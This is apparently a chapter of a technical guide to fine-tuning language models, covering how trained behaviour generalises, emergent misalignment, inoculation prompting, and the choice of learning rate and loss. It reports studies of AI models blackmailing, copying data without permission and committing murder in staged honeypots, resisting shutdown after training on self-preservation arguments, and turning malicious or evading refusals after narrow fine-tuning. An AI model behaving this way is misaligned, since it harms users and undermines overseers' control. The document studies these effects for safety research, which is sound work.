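Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the size of the gradients could also explain part of the gap. Claude already behaved well in 78 percent of the tests, and the filtered responses were its own, so it would have given most of their tokens high probability and changed little when trained on them. Responses written under a special prompt are less predictable once the prompt is removed, so training on them changes the model more, whatever they contain.

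The advice data are stronger evidence that behaviour carries over, because they differ so much from the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma, and Claude has no tools and nothing to gain. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing the human check. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well in the tests as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

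To make the advice data, Claude drafted dilemmas from small sections of the constitution and revised them to sound more like real users. It then answered them under a system prompt that encouraged constitutional behaviour, and rewrote each answer with the relevant section in context. Skipping this last rewrite removed almost all the benefit, even though the unrevised answers were written under the same system prompt. Revising the dilemmas made no clear difference.

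### Separating the reasons from better responses

The final rewrite can change the advice and tone as well as the reasons. Anthropic did not test responses that give the same advice without the reasons, so its experiments show that better responses generalize better, but not which improvement was responsible.

De la Fuente and Conmy built such versions for the two traits they used to compare writers. For animal welfare, they kept GPT-4.1's drafts and rewrites, which both give welfare reasons, and had it write a third, stripped version with practical reasons instead. For a question about a harmless spider, the advice in all three versions is to move it outdoors. The reason given in the rewrite is that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the reason in the stripped version is that moving the spider avoids a mess. On 200 new prompts, models trained on either version with welfare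 reasons expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on the stripped one. They also gave normal answers to coding questions, where animal welfare was irrelevant.

However, the judge scored how much concern for animals each response expressed, and the stripping had removed expressions of concern from the training text. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to voice a concern will voice it on new subjects. Scoring only what the model recommended would have been a better test of the effect of reasons.

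The self-preservation test has the opposite weakness. The stripped responses leave out the model's own stake, but they still argue against shutting it down and mention the context and unfinished work that would be lost. Training on the version with the most explicit reasons produced the strongest resistance in 36 simulated conversations, but this result only compares strong reasons with weaker ones.

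Of the three experiments, only the box experiment adds a reason while keeping the behaviour fixed, and that "reason" merely restates the rule. All the evidence comes from Claude and Qwen models. In each case, the people who wrote the training data also chose or built the tests, and mostly used models to score them. A developer has good reason to try demonstrations that include explanations, since the gains at Anthropic were large and extended to very different situations. The claim that the explanations themselves cause the gains is plausible but unproven. A developer could test it for a given behaviour by training one model on the full responses and another on the same responses with only the explanations removed.

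### Why training close to the test weakens the test

Training on honeypots and training on advice both cut misconduct to about 1 percent, but the advice result is stronger evidence that the model learned a general rule such as "don't harm people to reach a goal." A model trained on thousands of honeypots could do just as well on similar ones by learning only to "refuse in scenarios built like these." That narrow rule is a much less likely explanation for the model trained on advice alone, because that model never saw such a scenario in training.

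Among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from that data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice also scored best overall in a broad automated audit, ahead of those trained on at least ten times as many honeypot tokens.

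Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting around refusals. If the refund assistant mishandles machine-translated requests, the developer should train it on demonstrations of how to handle them. But if it sometimes promises money to get rid of an angry customer, the fault could show up in many other forms, and the developer should keep some of those forms out of training.

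### Documents and stories about the intended character

Like demonstrations, the synthetic documents recommended in the section on facts can teach a model rules for how to act. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave as Claude's constitution describes, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat. This model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than one that had only the chat training, though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything similar. The researchers think the stories changed the expectations about AIs that the model relies on in unfamiliar situations.

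Training on more text had a larger effect. A corpus of over 300 million tokens, mostly imitations of blog posts, academic papers and other ordinary documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. The best mixture, which emphasised positive stories, reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations to other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those psychological skills matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

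The 19 percent rate after training on documents is higher than the 1 percent after training on advice, but the two aren't directly comparable. The document training started from a base model, which then received generic chat training, while the advice training started from a finished assistant. The document figures also cover only blackmail.

A model may also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better blackmailed less, which is reassuring, although they had often trained on more documents too. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, so some of what a model learns about a named character may not apply when it speaks for itself.

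Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li, Kutasov and others introduced in 2026, trains a model on synthetic documents about a specification of its intended values, then on responses that follow the specification. The documents are meant to teach the model which of several possible rules the responses illustrate. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B, both fine-tuned on Claude's responses about the philosophy of impermanence. In staged scenarios, the version trained without the documents copied out data without permission 20.0 percent of the time, and the version trained with them never did. The murder rate was 4.7 percent without the documents and 8.7 percent with them, but the average rate across data copying and murder fell from 12.3 to 4.3 percent.

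That comparison may overstate the benefit of the documents. In De la Fuente and Conmy's own run without documents, which they used to test replay, average misconduct was only 2 to 3 percent, with almost no data theft. The high rate of theft seems to be specific to one released model. The documents therefore have no clear advantage on this test, though they may make the behaviour last longer (a later section covers this).

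### Emergent misalignment

A model can also learn a rule that is much too broad. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong ones, and training on correct answers to the same questions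 caused none. Safety training beforehand made little difference.

The effect is common but doesn't appear in most responses. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then sampled 30 responses to each of eight open-ended questions. Between 16.7 and 35 percent were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 percent after training on good answers from the same field.

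Harmless training data can also cause unwanted behaviour in new situations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes a model that was trained to use outdated names for birds and began to act as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. The old bird names were consistent with both "use old names for birds" and "write as someone from that time would".

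### Why the rule comes out too broad

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to characters the model learned in pretraining. To predict text well, a model has to represent many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. When it is fine-tuned on bad advice, treating the speaker as malicious makes that advice more probable, which lowers the loss. The same internal features influence its answers on other subjects, so those become malicious too.

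To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features. One feature that had become more active after the training responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in open models. When they strengthened one feature linked to "evil" jailbreak characters in Gemma 3 27B, 62 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, a higher rate than in any of their fine-tuning runs. Features chosen at random almost never had such an effect.

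Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. Fine-tuned models tended to give less malicious answers to prompts farther from the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. We would expect this pattern if training has more effect on prompts that are similar to the training prompts, as in Ren and Sutherland's equation.

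The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that fitted best. But they also changed the distance directly by turning medical advice into code, or insecure code into advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent, though the change in format could have caused part of the drop in other ways.

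They also found that training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed a model's internal activity in similar directions, while training on insecure code changed it in a nearly unrelated direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model worse. These results count against a single "misalignment direction" shared by all such models. The models may still use some of the same components, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

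The two explanations are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest. They point out that a model told to play an evil character is malicious however far the prompt is from the training data, whereas a fine-tuned one is not. So fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to another character everywhere, but it could still strengthen a malicious character more on prompts that resemble the training data. The steering experiments are good evidence that such features can produce the bad answers, and distance helps predict where those answers will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment varied between questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted this variation. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern for political views. The effect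 of training on liberal or conservative conversations weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, yet the training still influenced results on a test of gender bias.

The form of the training data also matters to anyone who generates demonstrations with a model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the malicious features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did.

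Wang and colleagues also found that the effect was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1 percent of answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on good health advice, 0.5 percent were. The effect may be harder to reverse than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and harmless training and found that most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.

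The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but with code they saw it only once 75 percent of the examples were insecure. The malicious feature was already more active at 5 percent bad data, when ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. A developer who checks only sampled answers can therefore miss a change that a larger share of bad data would make visible.

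### Training data that fit two behaviours

In emergent misalignment, a model applies a newly taught behaviour too broadly. A model can also lose a behaviour while training only on things it already does. In one series of experiments, mostly on a large Qwen model, every training prompt included a tag specifying English, and every response was in English. Before training, the model had followed such tags for any language. Afterwards, it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish. The training data was consistent with both following the tag and always answering in English, and the model shifted from the first behaviour to the second.

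The same thing happened when the prompt said "if the year is 2025, write like a child; otherwise write formally" and the year was always 2025 in training. The model later wrote like a child when the year was 2026 too. Mixing in ordinary instructions, up to 90 percent of the data, didn't prevent this. Varying the tag between English, French and German prevented it, because "answer in English" no longer fitted the data, but varying it between English, British English and Scottish English did not.

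The researchers found no general way to predict whether the model would follow its training or the request, so the developer has to test each case. Training on Spanish tags didn't stop the model from answering in English when asked. Training it to mention plants made it ignore a request to mention animals, but training it to mention elephants didn't make it ignore a request to mention cats.

Sometimes the data contain two traits and the developer wants only one. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model used both on unrelated prompts. They then added a system prompt to the training data saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish, and left it out during testing. The model now answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish,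 but not in capitals. They call this method inoculation prompting.

The gradient suggests why adding the prompt works. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 after an English question, and 0.95 when the system prompt says to speak Spanish. The prompt then cuts the upward push on that word's logit from 0.99 to 0.05. Because the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues used the reverse effect. They put a system prompt that encourages ruthlessness before well-behaved responses, which made those responses less probable and reduced misconduct further.

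To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. A similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw didn't reduce them. This fits Betley and colleagues' earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment when the user asks for it for teaching purposes. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), reported good results in four settings, including code that cheats on its tests. The prompts that best brought out the unwanted behaviour before training also suppressed it best afterwards, so a developer can compare candidate prompts without training on each.

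The unwanted behaviour may still appear under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation and two other common remedies, diluting the bad data with good data and fine-tuning on harmless conversations afterwards. All three could make a model look safe in standard tests while it remained broadly misaligned in certain contexts, which were hard to predict. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back malicious answers on other subjects.

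Part of the apparent benefit may also come from the model learning to behave one way when a fixed phrase is present and another way when it is absent. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns of this, though Tan and colleagues' neutral prompt failed, which suggests that a fixed phrase wasn't enough in their case. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses data in which nearly every example shows both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. It uses a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted behaviour, in varied contexts. This suppressed the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted one than inoculation alone.

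### Finding out which rule the model learned

A developer can look for rules the model might learn instead of the intended one by checking what all the demonstrations have in common besides the intended behaviour. Each shared feature could be the basis for such a rule, and for each rule the developer needs a test prompt where following it gives a different answer from following the intended one.

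| What the refund demonstrations share | Rule the model may have learned | Prompt that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer bought clothing | Ask for the order number only for clothing | A refund request for a gift card |
| Every message is about a refund | Ask for the order number in every reply | A question about opening hours |
| Every customer writes "I want to return..." | Respond to the phrase | "I want to return to your shop on Sunday. Are you open?" |
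| The assistant never accepts an exception | Refuse whatever the customer asks | A request that the policy clearly allows |

Prompt wording deserves its own row because models learn such shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models associate sentence patterns with particular subjects, and that people can exploit this to get past refusals in OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o. It recommends varying sentence structure within each subject as well as between subjects.

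When a test prompt shows that the model has learned the wrong rule, the developer should write demonstrations in which the intended rule and the wrong one lead to different replies. Suppose the assistant asks for an order number when a customer wants to know the opening hours. A demonstration that answers this question directly would rule out "ask in every reply", but another hundred refund requests would not, because both rules produce the same reply to them. Several such questions on different subjects are better than one, and the developer should reserve at least one subject for testing.

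## Setting the length, strength and loss of training

Once the demonstrations are ready, the developer chooses how many times to train on them, how far each update moves the weights and how much each token counts in the loss. The batch size is the number of demonstrations whose gradients the software averages for one update, so

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{demonstrations} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

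With 1,000 demonstrations and a batch size of 32, the refund assistant gets about 31 updates per epoch. The learning rate, which sets the strength of each update, usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls, often along a cosine curve.

The advice from research on these settings seems to conflict. Studies of reasoning traces support long and fairly strong training, while studies of forgetting support small learning rates.

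### Scores that fall before they rise

The broad gains that Ren and colleagues got from long reasoning traces built up unevenly. After one epoch (80 updates), the 14-billion-parameter model had improved a lot in mathematics but only a little in programming and science, and it had got worse at following instructions and answering open-ended questions. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the training helped only with mathematics.

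Over eight epochs, most scores outside mathematics fell, recovered and ended above their starting level. Mathematics scores dipped only briefly, and only in some runs. Response length rose steeply at first and then declined, and responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest. As scores recovered, a smaller share of each response followed unproductive paths.

Response length is a convenient signal because it can be measured without an answer key. It also contributes to the dip, since a response cut off at the token limit has no final answer and scores zero.

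The pattern was similar when the traces solved programming problems and when the starting model was Granite-4.1-8B. Gemma 3 27B also ended with good scores, but they moved more erratically during training. But models trained on the uneven human solutions from NuminaMath recovered little or not at all, and the same was true of the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the good traces. If responses are getting shorter and scores have begun to rise, more training is likely to help. If neither has happened after several epochs, the problem is more likely to be the demonstrations or the starting model than the length of training.

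### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Longer training could help because it repeats each example or simply because it updates the model more times. Ren and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the 14-billion-weight model 640 updates in three ways. Scores are in percent.

| Demonstrations | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
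| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The runs with a batch size of 32 had the same number of updates, and each processed about 20,000 demonstrations, counting repeats. The only planned difference was whether the model trained on many examples once or on fewer examples eight times. Repetition raised the AIME score by almost 14 points.

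The run with a batch size of 256 processed eight times as many demonstrations, so it needed roughly eight times the computation. It had more distinct examples and larger batches than the run on 2,500 examples. Ren and colleagues attribute its higher scores to the greater variety of examples. That is plausible, but averaging over 256 examples also makes each update less noisy. The researchers did not train on the 2,500 examples with the larger batch, so their results can't separate the two effects.

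Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested much heavier repetition. They trained three base models on traces covering mathematics, code, instructions and conversation. The batch size was one, and every run in the table had 51,200 updates. The table gives average percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Its last column shows how often the Olmo model's most probable token matched the next token in the training responses.

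| Epochs × demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens ranked first (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Repetition gave better results even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 examples. The gains levelled off when the model had almost memorised its training data. The smallest model memorised fastest, reaching 96 percent of tokens after eight epochs, and its accuracy then declined. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop adding epochs.

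Much of the improvement came from learning to finish responses. Single-epoch Olmo models ended only 24 percent of their responses within 30,000 tokens, compared with 89 percent after 32 epochs. Accuracy can't exceed the share of responses that reach an answer, so the single-epoch models were bound to score badly however well they reasoned. The experiment is strong evidence that repetition teaches a model to complete long responses, but weaker evidence that it improves reasoning. Repetition may therefore help less when the demonstrations are short replies like the refund assistant's.

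Whether additional data helped depended on which model produced it. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo on mathematics solutions from two Qwen3 teachers and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. When they raised the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600, the best result rose from 55.0 to 66.6 percent with the teacher that had 8 billion weights, but fell from 54.0 to 49.5 percent with the one that had 0.6 billion.

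Gekhman and colleagues' experiments showed that repeating demonstrations is riskier when they contain facts the model doesn't know. The argument for training for many epochs applies to demonstrations of a procedure, once the developer has checked their facts.

### Signs of overfitting

Developers often stop training when the validation loss, measured on held-out demonstrations, starts to rise. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, this loss rose substantially while accuracy on the reasoning tests improved. The models had become more confident in wording that differed from the held-out traces, which raises the loss even when the reasoning is sound. For long responses with many acceptable wordings, scoring sampled answers is a better way to judge checkpoints than validation loss.

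Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight model more aggressively in stages to look for real overfitting. Their standard run lasted eight epochs, with a learning rate that decayed from a peak of 0.00005. When they doubled the run to 16 epochs, most scores stayed stable or kept improving. When they also kept the learning rate constant, some scores outside mathematics declined late in training. With a constant rate of 0.0001 for 16 epochs, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, and responses began to get longer again.

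Longer responses can indicate too little training or too much. The developer can usually tell which by looking at earlier checkpoints, because an overtrained model's responses will have become shorter and its scores will have peaked before the responses grew again. Saving checkpoints throughout the run also lets the developer go back to the best one.

### The case for a small learning rate

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* gives different advice. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning. They measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The table shows the averages over the three models, in percent.

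| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| 0.000005 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

Raising the learning rate fivefold improved performance on the target task by 2.4 points but reduced general ability by 31 points. For the Gemma model, the higher rate didn't help with the medical task.

The researchers offer a theoretical reason. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new data, they show that under certain assumptions the rise in loss on the old data is at most

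$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective step size and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the theory never guarantees zero damage. It is also only an upper limit, and actual damage can be much lower.

The same analysis suggests that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of low-probability tokens per example, so four times as many such tokens would halve it. This fits a result from sorting products into four categories, where the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one when the training responses contained only the category, but clearly worse when they also contained reasoning.

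In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach confirmed the main finding with a wider range of settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the US bar exam, and tracked nine kinds of existing ability. When they chose the settings by the chemistry score alone, the model gained about 37 points in chemistry and lost 8.5 points of existing ability on average. When they chose by the sum of new and existing ability, it gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4.

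On the bar exam, a low learning rate can sharply reduce what a model gains from training. The best overall setting gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of existing ability. When that loss was limited to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3, whereas a related method that trains on the model's own samples gained 18.5. Results for Galician, a language of north-western Spain, are similar. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that after ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B's answers beat or tied the untrained model's 89.0 percent of the time, but its general scores fell by an average of 14.3 points. A small learning rate reduced that fall to 0.7 points, but the model then won or tied only 77.5 percent of the time.

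More epochs don't fully make up for a lower learning rate. When Joshi and colleagues extended training at a low rate from two epochs to three, the new skill improved slightly but remained weaker than after two epochs at a higher rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that large and small learning rates produce qualitatively different models even when training reaches the same loss.

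### How both findings can hold

Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning to lose. They also trained on traces containing habits, such as checking a result, that are useful in science and programming as well as mathematics. Training could therefore disturb the other abilities at first and improve them later. A set of medical calculations teaches little that helps a model write programs, so further training on it has no obvious way to restore a lost programming skill.

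The studies also had different goals. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how much new ability the model could gain, and a smaller learning rate made the already weak results after one epoch worse. The studies of forgetting started with models that had abilities worth keeping, so slightly worse performance on the target task was acceptable if it preserved those abilities.

This explanation is an inference, because no study has trained both kinds of starting model on both kinds of data across a range of learning rates. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training, which is also when scores dipped in Ren and colleagues' study. Joshi and colleagues' main runs lasted only two epochs, so they can't show whether the lost abilities would have come back with more training.

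Eight epochs at Ren and colleagues' learning rate is a sensible first trial for a base model learning to reason from long traces. For a finished assistant such as the refund model, the developer should start with a low learning rate and raise it only if the new behaviour stays too weak.

Joshi and colleagues suggest an efficient way to search:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
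2. If average general ability falls by more than two points, try lower rates. Otherwise try higher ones, halving the remaining range each time.
3. Choose the tested setting with the highest sum of target score and general ability.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that learning rate, and repeat the search only if the sum improves.

This took four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best sum for the bar exam. Small batches work well here because they give the model more updates per epoch, and at low learning rates they caused no extra forgetting. The search does require tests of general ability, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved showed which runs would forget badly. Three tests, of academic knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same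 choices as the full set of nine. (The next section covers how to measure forgetting and how it relates to KL divergence.)

### Changing how much each token counts

The standard loss has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Some of those tokens are part of the behaviour the developer wants, but others come from typing errors, skipped steps or quirks of style. Several alternative losses therefore reduce the effect of improbable tokens.

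The simplest one minimises $-p_y$, the negative probability of the demonstrated token, instead of $-\log p_y$. Because $\log p_y$ changes at a rate of $1/p_y$ times the change in $p_y$, the gradient for the logit $z_k$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial(-p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_y\,\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_y\,(p_k - t_k)$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the token's current probability. The table shows the resulting upward push on the demonstrated token's logit.

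| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under $-\log p$ | Push under $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Under the loss $-p$, a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the gradient it gets under the usual loss, $-\log p$. In the four-token example from the first section, one step towards D raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.043. The same step under $-p$ would raise it to only 0.0102.

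*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same update as the $-p$ loss from reinforcement learning. Viewed as RL, ordinary SFT gives the demonstrated token a reward of $1/p_y$, which is very large when the token is improbable. The paper's method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by $p_y$, which makes the reward 1 for every demonstrated token. The software treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, so DFT has the same gradient as the $-p$ loss.

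Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 percent on five mathematics tests before training, 18.0 percent after standard SFT and 31.6 percent after DFT. On a set of olympiad problems, standard SFT lowered the model's score from 15.9 to 12.6 percent, while DFT raised it to 27.1 percent.

### When the alternative loss helps

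Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found that the better loss depends on how well the starting model already predicts the demonstrations. They treat both losses as members of one family:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the same gradient as $-p$, and letting $\alpha$ approach 0 gives that of $-\log p$. Each update raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ shifts training towards tokens to which the model already gives a higher probability.

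In mathematics, two of the starting models gave the demonstrated tokens average probabilities of 0.81 and 0.76, and the $-p$ loss did clearly better than the standard loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 percent after training with the standard loss and 36.5 percent with $-p$. In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses did about equally well. In puzzles where the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of text characters, the average probability was about 0.01, and the standard loss did better because a model without useful expectations has to learn from tokens it gives low probability.

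The benefit in mathematics comes more from ignoring improbable tokens than from the exact shape of the loss. Li and colleagues tried a cruder method that kept the standard loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2 percent.

Both sets of mathematics results come from NuminaMath, the source of the uneven human solutions that made several models worse in Ren and colleagues' tests. The improbable tokens in such data may often mark a missing step or an unfamiliar style, so ignoring them would protect the model. These results don't show that $-p$ would also be the better loss on clean solutions. A developer with poor demonstrations should consider rewriting them before changing the loss.

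The $-p$ loss is a bad choice when the new behaviour depends on a few improbable tokens. In the earlier example, the starting model gives "Could" a probability of 0.004 as the first word of "Could you send me your order number?" and gives each of the next seven tokens 0.8. Under $-p$, the push on "Could" falls from 0.996 to 0.004, while each later token still gets 0.16. Training would then mostly raise the probability of tokens that were already likely. The reply's average probability of 0.70 seems to favour $-p$ by Li and colleagues' measure, so a developer should check the decisive tokens as well as the average.

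### Other ways to reweight the training

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* introduced, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$w = \max\left(p^{1/\tau},\; w_{\min}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the median of the responses' average losses in the current batch. At $\tau = 1$ the method is the same as DFT except for the minimum weight. At $\tau = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 0.04. The minimum keeps very improbable tokens from dropping out of the training altogether, and *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it at 0.01 when using TALR as a baseline.

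At the higher learning rate on the medical calculations, TALR raised average general ability from 38.1 to 50.2 percent and lowered the target score from 55.8 to 54.2. Lowering the learning rate protected general ability far more. With the standard loss, it kept general ability at 69.2 percent and scored 53.4 on the target. In the Galician experiment, DFT did better than the small learning rate, winning or tying 80.0 percent of the time while general scores rose by 2.4 points. Low-rank adaptation gave little protection there, and general scores fell by an average of 13.4 points. Tuning the learning rate first makes sense, then trying DFT or TALR if the trade-off is still unacceptable.

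*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that common, easy tokens dominate training at the expense of the rare tokens that decide whether reasoning is correct. This is wrong for a single token, because the standard loss gives an easy token a small push, but it could be true over a whole response. A thousand tokens with probability 0.99 have a combined push of 10, compared with about 5 for five tokens with probability 0.01. Whether the easy tokens interfere with the hard ones depends on how much their gradients overlap, which these totals don't measure.

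All these methods still minimise an average, which can hide failures on individual examples. A refund assistant might almost never promise money too early overall, yet do so regularly for one unusual kind of request. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, add a separate requirement for each training example:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_0(i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(i) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

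Here $\ell_0$ is the main loss and $\ell$ measures what the developer wants to limit. In the safety test, the model had to assign a refusal at least a certain probability on every harmful prompt and keep that probability below another threshold on every harmless one. Each example has its own multiplier, which increases while the model violates that example's requirement, giving the example more weight in later updates.

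A mislabelled or impossible example could distort the whole run, so the method can relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. In tests with small models on safety, tool use and ranking search results, the method reduced the worst violations and mostly preserved performance. The limits apply only to the training examples, so the developer still has to test the model's behaviour on new prompts.

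### Examples the model doesn't learn

Training can leave some demonstrations unlearned even after the average loss has stopped falling. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own training data from ten data sets. They turned each demonstration into a multiple-choice question, with the training response as the correct option, and ran it five times. They called an example unlearned if the model was wrong all five times. On average, 15.3 percent of the examples were unlearned.

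That number depends on how hard the wrong options are. A model that guessed independently among four options in each of five runs would have a 76 percent chance of being right at least once, so the test misses many examples that the model doesn't know. Choosing the right option is also a different task from writing the response, which is what the model was trained to do.

Xue and colleagues identified five causes and tried a remedy for each:

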